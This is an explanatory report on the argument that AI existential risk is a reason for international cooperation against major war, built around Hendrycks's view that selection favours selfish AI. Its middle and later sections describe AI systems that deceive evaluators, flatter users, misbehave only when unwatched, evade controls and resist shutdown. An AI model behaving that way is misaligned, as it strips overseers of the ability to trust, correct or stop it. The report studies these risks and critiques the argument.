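# Existential risk from advanced AI as an argument for international cooperation to prevent major war

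## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the writing on it concerns how to build AI systems that do what people want and how to stop companies from releasing ones that don't. Some scientists and politicians also see the risk as a reason for states to cooperate even with their enemies, above all to prevent a war between the great powers. They argue that AI able to adapt and evolve could displace or destroy the human species, and that rivalry between states makes this more likely.

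Few people state the whole of this argument at once. Laid end to end, it has five premises:

1. AI systems can adapt and evolve. They vary, people or machines copy the versions that do best, and the copies keep most of what made those versions succeed.
2. This process could cost humanity its control over AI, or its survival.
3. Military rivalry and war strengthen the process, and AI in turn makes war likelier or worse.
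4. A danger to all gives rivals a reason to cooperate.
5. Workable agreements exist, which states could sign and whose observance they could check.

If all five premises hold, states ought to work together to prevent major war and to restrain the kinds of AI that rivalry would otherwise produce. But each premise can fail separately, and some failures would weaken the argument more than others.

Humans might control which AI systems survive so tightly that premise 1 is true only in the loose sense that cars evolve. That would defeat the evolutionary version of the argument, but the danger would remain. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) contrasts the evolutionary view with another account of AI risk, in which unreliable training gives a powerful system the wrong goals. That account does not depend on evolution. Premise 2 could be false even if premise 1 is true, since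 wheat has evolved in human fields for about ten thousand years without displacing people. AI that did not threaten the human species might still start wars, so half of premise 3 would still hold.

Premise 3 is doubtful if firms competing for customers would build the same dangerous systems in a world at peace. Preventing war would still be a very good idea, but it would barely reduce the danger from AI. Premise 4 fails if governments see the danger but prefer to win anyway. Premise 5 fails if they want an agreement but can't find one they can verify, meaning one that lets each party check whether the others are keeping it.

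The argument has five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). This weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because premise 2 requires only that a catastrophe be possible, and a government may reasonably do a good deal to avoid even a small chance of one. Doubt about the later premises is more damaging, because a treaty that states won't sign or can't verify protects no one, even if the danger is real.

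### What the terms mean

An *existential risk* is a risk of extinction or of some other loss from which humanity could never recover. Russell and Einstein (1955) wrote in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, an appeal against nuclear war, that the world might recover within a few centuries if bombs killed everybody in London, New York and Moscow. They also warned that radioactive dust drifting over the whole earth might leave nobody to recover, which makes the dust an existential risk, unlike the loss of the three cities.

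A *major war* is a war that great powers fight directly against each other, with a real chance that someone uses nuclear weapons. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would count, but the Vietnam War does not, because American troops fought an ally of the Soviet Union rather than the Soviet Union itself.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including those of physicists, lawyers and generals. A chess program that beats every champion but can do nothing else is not superintelligent.

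*Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. It can happen without a robot uprising, for example if an AI runs a national power grid so completely that engineers who notice it misbehaving cannot switch it off without blacking out the country. Hendrycks expects capable agents to become embedded in power grids and financial systems in this way.

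In the study of international relations, a *security dilemma* arises when one state's measures to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. For example, if a country builds a missile shield, its neighbour may fear that its own missiles no longer deter anyone and build more of them, leaving the first country facing a larger arsenal than before. This can happen even if neither country wants a fight. The dilemma matters for AI because a government that speeds up its military AI purely for defence gives its rivals a reason to speed up theirs and spend less time on testing.

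### Three ways in which war enters

An *AI-driven war* is one that AI causes, starts or escalates, whether by shifting the balance of power between states, by speeding up decisions until leaders have no time to think, or by acting on its own. Concern about such wars does not depend on arguments about evolution or superintelligence. More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome on 16 July 2026. The assembly behind it warned that combining the two technologies is eroding human control over existential decisions, and urged leaders to halt both arms races (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

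The pressure of war can also produce dangerous AI. Hendrycks gives a hypothetical case in which two great powers are at war. One side's leaders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy. If they hold back while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose the war. Hendrycks argues that rational leaders may take the gamble, although it could kill everyone.

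Suppose, using invented figures, that a country facing certain defeat could avert it by giving its AI autonomy, at a 10% risk of losing control. The gamble looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks losing control is less than ten times as bad as losing the war. If autonomy would bring only an even chance of victory, provided the country kept control, the threshold drops to about five and a half times. In peacetime most people would surely consider extinction far more than ten times as bad as defeat. But those who fight wars often regard them as struggles for existence, as Hendrycks notes, and a leader who expects defeat to end the nation may see little difference between the two outcomes. The enemy's leaders can reason the same way. If each side runs an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%, but each side counts only its own 10%. The example shows that war can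 produce AI that nobody can control even if no one is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

Finally, AI can be the common danger that reconciles rivals. Hendrycks argues from biology that an outside threat can lead individuals to set aside their differences. In this role AI is a reason for peace, much as an approaching asteroid would be.

Writers on the subject tend not to distinguish these roles, though evidence for one may have no bearing on another. A language model that recommends a nuclear strike in a war game is evidence that AI could cause a war, but it has no bearing on whether AI evolves, or whether Beijing and Washington would cooperate if it did. The remedies differ too. An agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches addresses AI as a cause of war but does not reduce the pressure to automate everything else on the battlefield. War as a pressure and AI as a reconciler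 are also in tension, because hostility between states raises the danger, which gives them more reason to cooperate, but destroys the trust that cooperation needs.

### Two older arguments

The argument's two parts, one about evolving machines and one about abolishing war, developed separately and long before modern AI.

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". He asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as masters of the earth, and answered that people were building their own successors. He argued that machines descend from simpler machines, going back to the lever, and that usefulness to humans shapes them as natural selection (the spread of variants that leave more copies) shapes plants and animals.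 Useless features persist as vestiges, like the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad foot for standing the pipe on a table. Some types of machine die out, and Butler thought the watch might one day drive the clock to extinction.

The letter is partly a joke, but it makes a serious point about dependence. Butler wrote that machines could not do without people, who fed them, repaired them and above all made new ones. That would hold until machines could reproduce by themselves, which humans had every incentive to help them do. Even then, Butler expected people to be kept roughly as people keep dogs and horses, not slaughtered, and thought they might be quite comfortable. The letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this proves impossible, human servitude has already begun. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas comparing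 technology with evolving life, credits the botanist Asa Gray with a similar, earlier comparison in 1860. Premises 1 and 2 are both recognisably in Butler's letter, but it does not mention rivalry between nations.

That part comes from the Manifesto, which eleven scientists and thinkers signed and Russell released in London on 9 July 1955, after Einstein's death that April. By then the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy had failed, and both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Russell and Einstein started from the danger that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They did not claim this was certain, and their argument required only that no expert could rule it out.

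The Manifesto argued that humanity had to give up war itself, which would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". It described the hope that nations could ban nuclear weapons and go on fighting with others as "illusory". Once a war broke out, both sides would make hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised, because a side that kept its promise would lose to one that did not. The Manifesto still welcomed a ban as a first step, because it would ease tension and, if each side believed that the other had honestly carried it out, lessen the fear of a surprise attack.

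The Russell-Einstein Manifesto is less clear than its famous phrases suggest about how much its signatories wanted states to renounce. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* reads it as a demand to eliminate all war, since any war could turn nuclear. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a signatory, added a note limiting the renunciation to war as a means of settling differences between states. In the closing resolution, the signatories ask governments only to admit that a world war cannot serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. Of the three demands, this is the closest to the one this report examines.

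In Hendrycks's hypothetical war, as in the Manifesto's case against a mere ban, states abandon restraint because it would mean defeat. If that is right, promises to limit military AI are least reliable in war, the situation states made them for, and preventing the war comes first. The parallel is only partial, because hydrogen bombs threatened the species through war, so peace would have been an almost complete remedy, whereas AI could escape control in peacetime, in a company's data centre. Preventing major war would then remove one strong source of pressure and leave the others.

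The Manifesto did not end war, but it led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*.

### Who makes the argument now

Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, comes closest to making the whole argument. The paper ends with a call for companies and nations to "engage in unprecedented multi-lateral cooperation to extinguish competitive pressures", warning that economic and international competition will otherwise breed selfish AI. Hendrycks cites past treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on outer space as evidence that such cooperation is possible. The proposal covers competition in general, commercial as well as military, and preventing war is one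 part of it.

The best-known advocate in American politics is Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. On 29 April 2026, he brought together two researchers from North American universities, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, and two from China, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, for a public discussion at the Capitol. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), Sanders cited a 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sanders said governments had cooperated on both and could do so again. Tegmark warned that companies were trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Zeng thought existing systems already posed catastrophic risks because people overestimate what they understand.

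Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, stated premise 4 most directly. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue told Sanders, according to the transcript in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's I-AIIG. Xue proposed that the US and China start with shared safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. Xue said so little had happened because people are unsure what the risks are, the technology moves faster than the rules, and geopolitics keeps the main AI powers apart. Xue also called the idea of a US-China race inaccurate, arguing that the real contest is among companies. But if states aren't racing, geopolitics should be a smaller obstacle than Xue suggests, and premise 3 is somewhat weaker too.

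Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that, before the meeting began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate AI, and said the real threat to safety was any other nation setting the global standard. Sanders replied, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could sit down with scientists. This answers Bessent's complaint about the invitations but not his larger claim that a safe outcome depends on American leadership, which a negotiated standard might weaken. People who take the danger seriously can have similar doubts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Axios for *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*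 (2026) that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI only from a position of strength.

In *AI's greatest risk*, a Philippine Inquirer columnist raises a more discouraging objection. What counts as an AI risk is still disputed, whereas blast, radiation and fallout are stark, objective dangers. The columnist suspects that states now compete over the definition of AI risk, so that each new warning gives them one more thing to disagree about. Russell and Einstein had an easier task because they could point to Hiroshima and to the Japanese fishermen poisoned by fallout from the Bikini test.

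In September 2026, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat, used to head the organisation that inspects for compliance with the ban on chemical weapons. His experience is relevant because premise 5 is most open to doubt where it concerns inspection.

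Four days later The Elders, the group of former leaders to which Robinson belongs, published their own principles on AI. They blamed commercial and geopolitical competition for driving out cooperation and called on the United States and China to begin negotiating common safety standards. They also wanted leaders to reject weapons that select their own targets. But they said the aim was not to slow progress, and that agreements could leave room for commercial competition. Hendrycks would presumably find this too mild. The Elders' more modest programme may be enough unless competition itself favours dangerous systems, in which case common standards would have to withstand a pressure that the Elders propose to leave in place.

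## The theory that natural selection favours dangerous AI

The evolutionary part of the argument rests largely on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in which Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people could lose control of their future to them. Hendrycks wrote for a wide audience and argued mostly by analogy, using lions, web browsers and ideologies. In 2026, several researchers examined whether the reasoning still works when stated in exact terms.

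### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection occurs. The members of a population must differ (variation). Later members must resemble the earlier ones from which they derive (retention). Some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't refer to genes or life, so they can apply to technology. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft moved to a new browser based on the same technology as Chrome. Chrome's design now spreads through a rival's product too.

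Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions. He expects many AI agents rather than one all-powerful system, because buyers have different needs and because a group of differing systems usually makes fewer errors than any one of them. Buyers will also set different limits. For example, one company might forbid its agent to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might only tell it to avoid getting caught. The retention condition is even easier to meet, since developers adapt old models to make new ones, and reuse architectures and data even when they train from scratch.

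AI systems differ in fitness because people copy those that are accurate and cheap and drop those that aren't. But less welcome traits can also help a system spread. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one that is easy to switch off and one so entangled in its owner's daily business that switching it off would be a nuisance. The owner is much more likely to get rid of the first. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the present-day example of social media platforms, which keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hook users and discontinue the others. A platform that refuses loses out to its competitors.

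This is hard to dispute, mainly because the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists car designs, languages, legal systems and musical genres among the things that meet them. He adds that many of these pose no threat to humanity, because they aren't agents or can't exist without people. So the danger from AI has to come from something besides meeting the conditions. Both the intensity of the evolutionary pressure and the traits it favours are open questions, though Hendrycks writes in his conclusion that only the intensity remains in question once the conditions hold.

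An appendix to the paper gives a stricter version of the conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help cause the difference in spread, and variation must pass to the next generation "without developmental bias", meaning that no other process systematically pushes the offspring in one direction. AI developers routinely push their systems in chosen directions, and safety training is one attempt to do so. Godfrey-Smith's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so selection can still occur among AIs that fail to meet them, but one cannot then predict the outcome from selection alone.

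### What "selfish" means

A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last, because its carriers would leave fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks calls the lion's behaviour selfish, meaning that it helps the information an individual carries to spread, often at the expense of others. Selfishness in this sense requires no malice, planning or awareness. In his lecture slides, Hendrycks describes it as "egoistic+nepotistic", because helping kin also counts. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but its behaviour is still selfish in this sense because it saves relatives that share its genes. AIs that helped only other AIs would be selfish in the same way.

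This definition is broad. According to Hendrycks, an AI that automates a task and puts people out of work has behaved selfishly even if it has no concept of a human. The same is true of an AI so charming that its users would be outraged at a proposal to delete it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A trait can meet the first definition but not the second. For example, a spam filter that spreads because it catches more spam is propagating its own information, but only at the expense of spammers and worse filters.

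In everyday speech, a selfish agent puts its own interests first and will cheat or hurt others to serve them. Hendrycks's argument shifts from the technical sense of "selfish" towards this one. It is close to true by definition that selection favours whatever spreads best, but the claim that it favours AIs which deceive people and seize power is much bigger and needs evidence about what makes AIs spread. Hendrycks himself explains in an appendix that selfishness in the technical sense need not involve collusion, power-seeking or even self-preservation, which weakens the link between the two senses. For example, an agent may spread its information better by giving resources away to its offspring, and elephants in places without predators evolve to be smaller and weaker.

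Hendrycks argues that an agent willing to break the law when it won't get caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more, so it should do at least as well. This is true if the agent judges the risks correctly and nobody can tell the two kinds of agent apart in advance. If customers can tell them apart, they may pay more for the law-abiding agent because they trust it, which would put the other at a disadvantage.

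### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes in any population whose members leave different numbers of successors. Hendrycks relies on it to extend Darwin's logic beyond biology. It reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the amount of the trait that a system has. If the trait is simply present or absent, z is 1 or 0.
- z̄ is the average of z over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next.
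- w is a system's fitness, here the number of copies it leaves in the next round, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Δz is the average trait value among a system's copies minus the system's own value. It is zero if the copies are faithful.
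- E means the average over the population before copying.

The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of everything that changes the trait between a system and its copies, such as errors, retraining or deliberate redesign.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the AI systems in use bend rules to finish their tasks. Each of these leaves 1.2 copies per round, because customers like the results, even though none asked for a rule-bending AI. Each of the others leaves 1.0, so average fitness is 1.1. The average of w times z is 0.6, and the product of their averages is 0.55, so the covariance is 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives about 0.045. If all copies are faithful, the second term is zero, and the share of rule-benders rises from 50% to 54.5% in one round. After ten rounds it is about 86%.

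If developers correct a fraction m of the rule-bending copies in each round, the second term becomes negative. With m at 10%, selection adds 4.5 percentage points in the first round and correction removes about 5.5, so the share falls to 49.1%. It keeps falling until it settles at 1 − 6m, in this case 40%. It stops there because correction always removes the same fraction of rule-bending copies, while the rule-benders' lead over the average system grows as they become rarer and more of their competitors are rule-keepers. The trait dies out only if developers correct at least one in six rule-bending copies in every round.

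The first term requires only a covariance, so rule-bending can spread without benefiting a system, provided it tends to accompany a trait that does. Hendrycks's account of the history of AI fits this pattern better than his lion example does. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Systems that learn for themselves displaced such programs because they performed better, and they were also opaque, though nobody selected for that. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that harmful traits arose among competing AI agents without being directly rewarded.

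### How strong the selection is

The rule-benders' 20% advantage is only a convenient assumption, but all the results that followed depend on it. This table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Advantage in copies per round | Share after ten rounds, from 50%, without correction | Copies that developers must correct to eliminate the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 1 in 51 |
| 10% | 72% | 1 in 11 |
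| 20% | 86% | 1 in 6 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 1 in 2 |

Lewontin's conditions hold in every row. Ordinary quality control might keep out a trait with a 2% advantage, but it almost certainly wouldn't keep out one with a 100% advantage. Hendrycks expects selection pressure to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different AIs, or if economic or international competition is fierce. Those are sensible reasons to expect more pressure, but he does not estimate how much advantage any harmful trait confers.

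### Which traits it favours

Natural selection can also work against rule-bending. If courts and customers punish rule-bending systems so that they leave only 0.9 copies per round for every copy other systems leave, their share falls from 50% to about 26% in ten rounds.

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen criticised it in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He objected that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, offered a series of verbal arguments rather than the kind of model used in evolutionary biology and economics. Cowen wanted any such model to include two simple facts. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and few employers look for ruthless staff. The second is that people can reward AIs according to results, as they do with human agents, and stop investing in those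 that shirk.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model of roughly this kind. In it, a family of identical AI agents must repeatedly choose between finishing a task and keeping a rule. Each round rewards one of the two choices, and only the copies that made it reproduce. If testers reward only finished tasks, the family that always puts the task first grows fastest. But if people reward the task in 80% of rounds and the rule in 20%, that family dies out after five rounds on average, because a single round that rewards the rule eliminates every copy. The family that grows fastest in this case has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule.

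This supports Cowen in part, because the same process produces opposite behaviour under different rewards. But it depends on the extreme assumption that a wrong choice leaves no copies at all, and on all copies being judged the same way at once. If each customer judged their own copy separately, always finishing the task would be the best policy, even though people reward rule-keeping a fifth of the time. Selection therefore seems more likely to restrain rule-breaking if a scandal hurts a whole family of models than if each violation loses the developer a single customer.

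An AI can also please people without serving their interests. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide which successors get computing power. The model assumes, without trying to show, that an AI earns computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that the two contributions add up. Under certain conditions, evolution then drives both capability and deception to the highest levels that the AIs can reach, so greater capability does not displace deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling judges but not the reward for gaming tests.

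Hendrycks had anticipated this difficulty. He argued that people who try to reward an AI for telling the truth actually reward it for saying what they think is true, which encourages flattery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also expects AI to flatter its users, but argues that selecting AI for usefulness makes it submissive, which is the opposite of selfish. The disagreement is partly about what "selfish" means, because an AI that spreads by flattering people is selfish in Hendrycks's technical sense. It is also about who does the selecting. Critics who compare AI with domesticated animals think humans do, though Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

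Harris's model also weakens the idea that evolution must produce ever fitter AIs. In biology, mutations are mostly small and random, so the second term of the Price equation is usually minor. An AI that designs its successor may change almost everything at once, so the second term can outweigh the first. Harris proves that fitness may then fall indefinitely. Fitness is certain to approach its maximum only under further assumptions, for instance that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of producing a version of itself that only makes exact copies.

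### Whether fast generations matter

A human generation takes decades, whereas Hendrycks expects AIs to go through several generations in a few minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime. He points out elsewhere that fruit flies have evolved noticeably in fewer than ten generations. If AIs can evolve noticeably in as few, people might have no time to react.

How quickly selection works depends on how long a generation lasts. If the rule-benders in the invented example keep their 20% advantage but start as one in a million of the population instead of half, they need about 76 generations to reach half. At one generation a minute, this takes an hour and a quarter. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which it puts at between three months and a year. The same change then takes between 19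 and 76 years. A program can copy itself in a second, but selection happens only when differences between the copies affect which of them survive, and when survival depends on customers, courts or battles, that usually takes longer than a second.

The difference in fitness must also last. If rule-benders leave 20% more copies than their competitors in one round and the competitors leave 20% more in the next, the rule-benders' share of the population returns to where it started every two rounds. Imitation can also erase an advantage. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares selection among fixed types with a process in which the less successful type also learns and passes on what it has learned. Learning makes the two types more alike, so selection between them weakens.

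That is only partly reassuring, because the population still moves towards whatever the environment rewards, and effective learning gets it there sooner than selection alone would. When Lo and Zhao let agents generate many variants of themselves and keep the best, adaptation sped up further. But if the evaluator had the wrong target, the extra variants only brought the agents to the wrong behaviour faster. Faster adaptation therefore makes Hendrycks's worry more urgent where the environment reliably rewards harmful behaviour, but adds little to it elsewhere.

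### Why evolved cooperation might leave humans out

Evolution has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry companions and ants that work all their lives for the queen. Hendrycks therefore considers whether the processes that produce cooperation in nature might make AI considerate towards people, and concludes that several of them would make it less considerate.

*Kin selection* favours helping relatives, because they carry many of the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper. Hendrycks reverses the inequality, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, not smaller, but this does not affect his conclusion. Humans share almost no heritable information with AIs, so r is near zero and selection would favour hardly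 any sacrifice by an AI for a human. Two copies of one model share nearly everything, so they might sacrifice a lot for each other. Hendrycks remarks that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not like AIs to treat them the way people treat cows.

Group selection favours traits that help a group to beat other groups. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members would die for one another would defeat most others. Hendrycks replies that group selection produces kindness within groups and cruelty between them, as among chimpanzees. He also argues that a mixed team of humans and AIs would win only if the humans contributed something, and compares a jury of adults with a jury of adults and toddlers. The comparison works only if people will eventually have nothing to contribute, a forecast that can't be derived from evolutionary theory.

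Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, looks more promising. Hendrycks accepts that it could work for a time but thinks it will fail once AIs are far more capable than any human, because people will have little left to offer. He compares this to the way humans cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens.

Lo and Zhao test this with a model in which an AI can spend a fraction c of its resources on helping people, who in turn reward AIs with extra resources. They find that mutual benefit makes helping spread only if people direct the reward at the AIs that helped. If helpful AIs make humanity richer and humanity then buys more AI of every sort, unhelpful AIs gain just as much without spending anything on helping. Let s be the chance that people reward a helpful AI, and 1 − s the chance that they mistakenly reward an unhelpful one. Complete helpfulness wins if rB ≥ c, where B is the size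 of the reward as a fraction of an AI's normal output and r = 2s − 1. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, except that r measures how accurately people reward helpful AIs instead of relatedness. If helping takes 10% of an AI's resources and people judge correctly nine times in ten, a reward of 12.5% is enough. If they judge correctly only six times in ten, the reward has to be 50%, and if they are guessing, no reward is large enough.

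Helpfulness can survive in this model in a second way. Copies of one AI can all fail together, for instance because of a fault in their shared software, and people may choose to restore the helpful ones first. Being helpful then acts as insurance, but its effect is small. Selection favours helpful behaviour only 20% of the time if such failures occur in 2% of rounds, helping carries a 10% penalty, people judge helpfulness perfectly and there are no other rewards. Once AIs can restore themselves with about a fifth of the capacity that people provide, selection doesn't favour helpful behaviour at all.

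The model supports Hendrycks's claim that reciprocity breaks down as AIs become self-sufficient. But reciprocity can survive a large gap in ability, as long as the more capable party still needs something from the other. It can also fail while AIs are still entirely dependent on people, if people can't tell which AIs have helped them. The comparison with ravens is therefore slightly misleading, since humans neglect ravens because they need nothing from them, not because ravens are less intelligent.

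Hendrycks argues that greater intelligence would make AIs moral in a way that protects people only if three assumptions hold: moral truths exist and can be discovered by reason, they are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI convinced that it should maximise total happiness, for example, might decide to replace humans with digital minds that need fewer resources to be happy. He thinks any of these assumptions might be true, but that it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on all of them.

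### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks proposes several remedies but regards none as sufficient alone. In terms of the Price equation, they either correct more of the harmful copies or reduce the advantage of harmful traits.

Constraints inside the AI belong mostly to the first kind. An artificial conscience, for example, is a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. Hendrycks also wants researchers to learn to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, and to use other networks to inspect them automatically. He prefers this to judging AIs by their behaviour, because an AI may behave well only while someone is watching. Volkswagen, for example, built cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road. Similarly, human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating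 it, since many aggressive people restrain themselves when they would be caught.

This is a serious problem for the worked example. Developers who correct a third of the rule-benders they can see will eliminate visible rule-bending, but any variant that hides its rule-bending keeps the full 20% advantage and spreads. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem when people restrict AIs based on imperfect evaluations. Penalties must be strong enough to deter, but if they are too strong, selection favours evading the controls or merely appearing to comply.

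Hendrycks's least familiar proposal is a coalition of AIs. He borrows the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans escaped the rule of the strongest by banding together against would-be tyrants. Hendrycks suggests that people help AIs with differing goals form a similar alliance against any AI that tries to seize power. He calls this alliance a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members united against humans. He would therefore keep AIs dependent on people, perhaps by designing them so that they can't function properly unless humans are doing well. But he expects evolution to favour AIs without this dependence, because they would work more efficiently, so the alliance might do little more than delay the danger.

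Regulation can reduce the advantage that dangerous AIs have. Hendrycks cites American aviation as a model, where the authorities must approve new aircraft designs and where deaths in commercial flying fell by 95% in twenty years. But aviation regulators learned largely from crashes, and he wants AI rules in place before disasters happen. He also advises against giving AIs legal rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread.

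National rules do little about competition between nations, so Hendrycks ends with cooperation between states. If an agreement halved the rule-benders' advantage from 20% to 10%, developers would need to correct one copy in eleven instead of one in six. A war could increase that advantage. If armies found that AIs with fewer restraints won battles, and those AIs doubled in number relative to the others each round, developers would have to correct half of all copies, just when their governments were least willing to let them. Hendrycks does not estimate how much of the pressure comes from rivalry between states and how much from firms competing for customers, so it is unclear from his paper how much peace would reduce it.

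## The dispute over whether AI is bred or evolving on its own

Hendrycks counts any process that meets Lewontin's conditions as natural selection, even if people do the selecting. He notes in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but argue that it largely determines what kind of AI will result.

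*Controlled breeding* means that humans choose which AI systems to copy. In *uncontrolled evolution*, AI systems copy themselves and no human chooses which ones survive. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that uncontrolled evolution would tend to produce selfish AI. They disagree about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution and whether controlled breeding is as safe as it sounds.

### Why breeding is less Darwinian

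Godfrey-Smith, whose stricter conditions Hendrycks quotes, treats evolution as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithful the copies are and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. An empire that outgrows its neighbours is a marginal case, because empires have no clear moment of reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich think AI is far from the textbook case of natural selection. Companies borrow features from their competitors' products, so AI lineages merge instead of branching like a family tree. Engineers also make large changes all at once, which is rare in biology. But Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight. Engineers can guide the changes, and developers, customers and regulators can choose which results survive. The choice of survivors matters more, since a breeder who keeps only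 docile animals will get docile animals even if the mutations are random.

In the wild, nearly every creature leaves more descendants if it protects itself and acquires resources, so blind selection often produces those habits. Breeders instead choose which animals reproduce. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet the outcome is close to the opposite of selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI is currently in the same position as dogs. GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing with other language models in the wild.

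Boudry and Friederich don't think competition between companies changes this, as long as customers and regulators want safety. Some early critics of nuclear power predicted that competing suppliers would gradually erode safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated. In aviation, the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am that helped to bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. They argue that these differences make safety harder to achieve but give no reason to expect AI to become selfish.

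That reassurance is limited. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that an army that breeds AI to be as lethal as possible has domesticated it, much as people have bred fighting dogs. Their objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that war would produce dangerous AI. A general who always picks the deadliest system is breeding AI with foresight, and the result is dangerous because the general is selecting for lethality.

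Boudry and Friederich also concede that uncontrolled evolution would be gravely dangerous. If AI systems copied themselves as computer viruses do, with variations, and competed for computing time and money, many generations of selection would probably leave systems that aggressively resist shutdown. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight in a vast walled park for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest on purpose, or that AI will get loose by accident.

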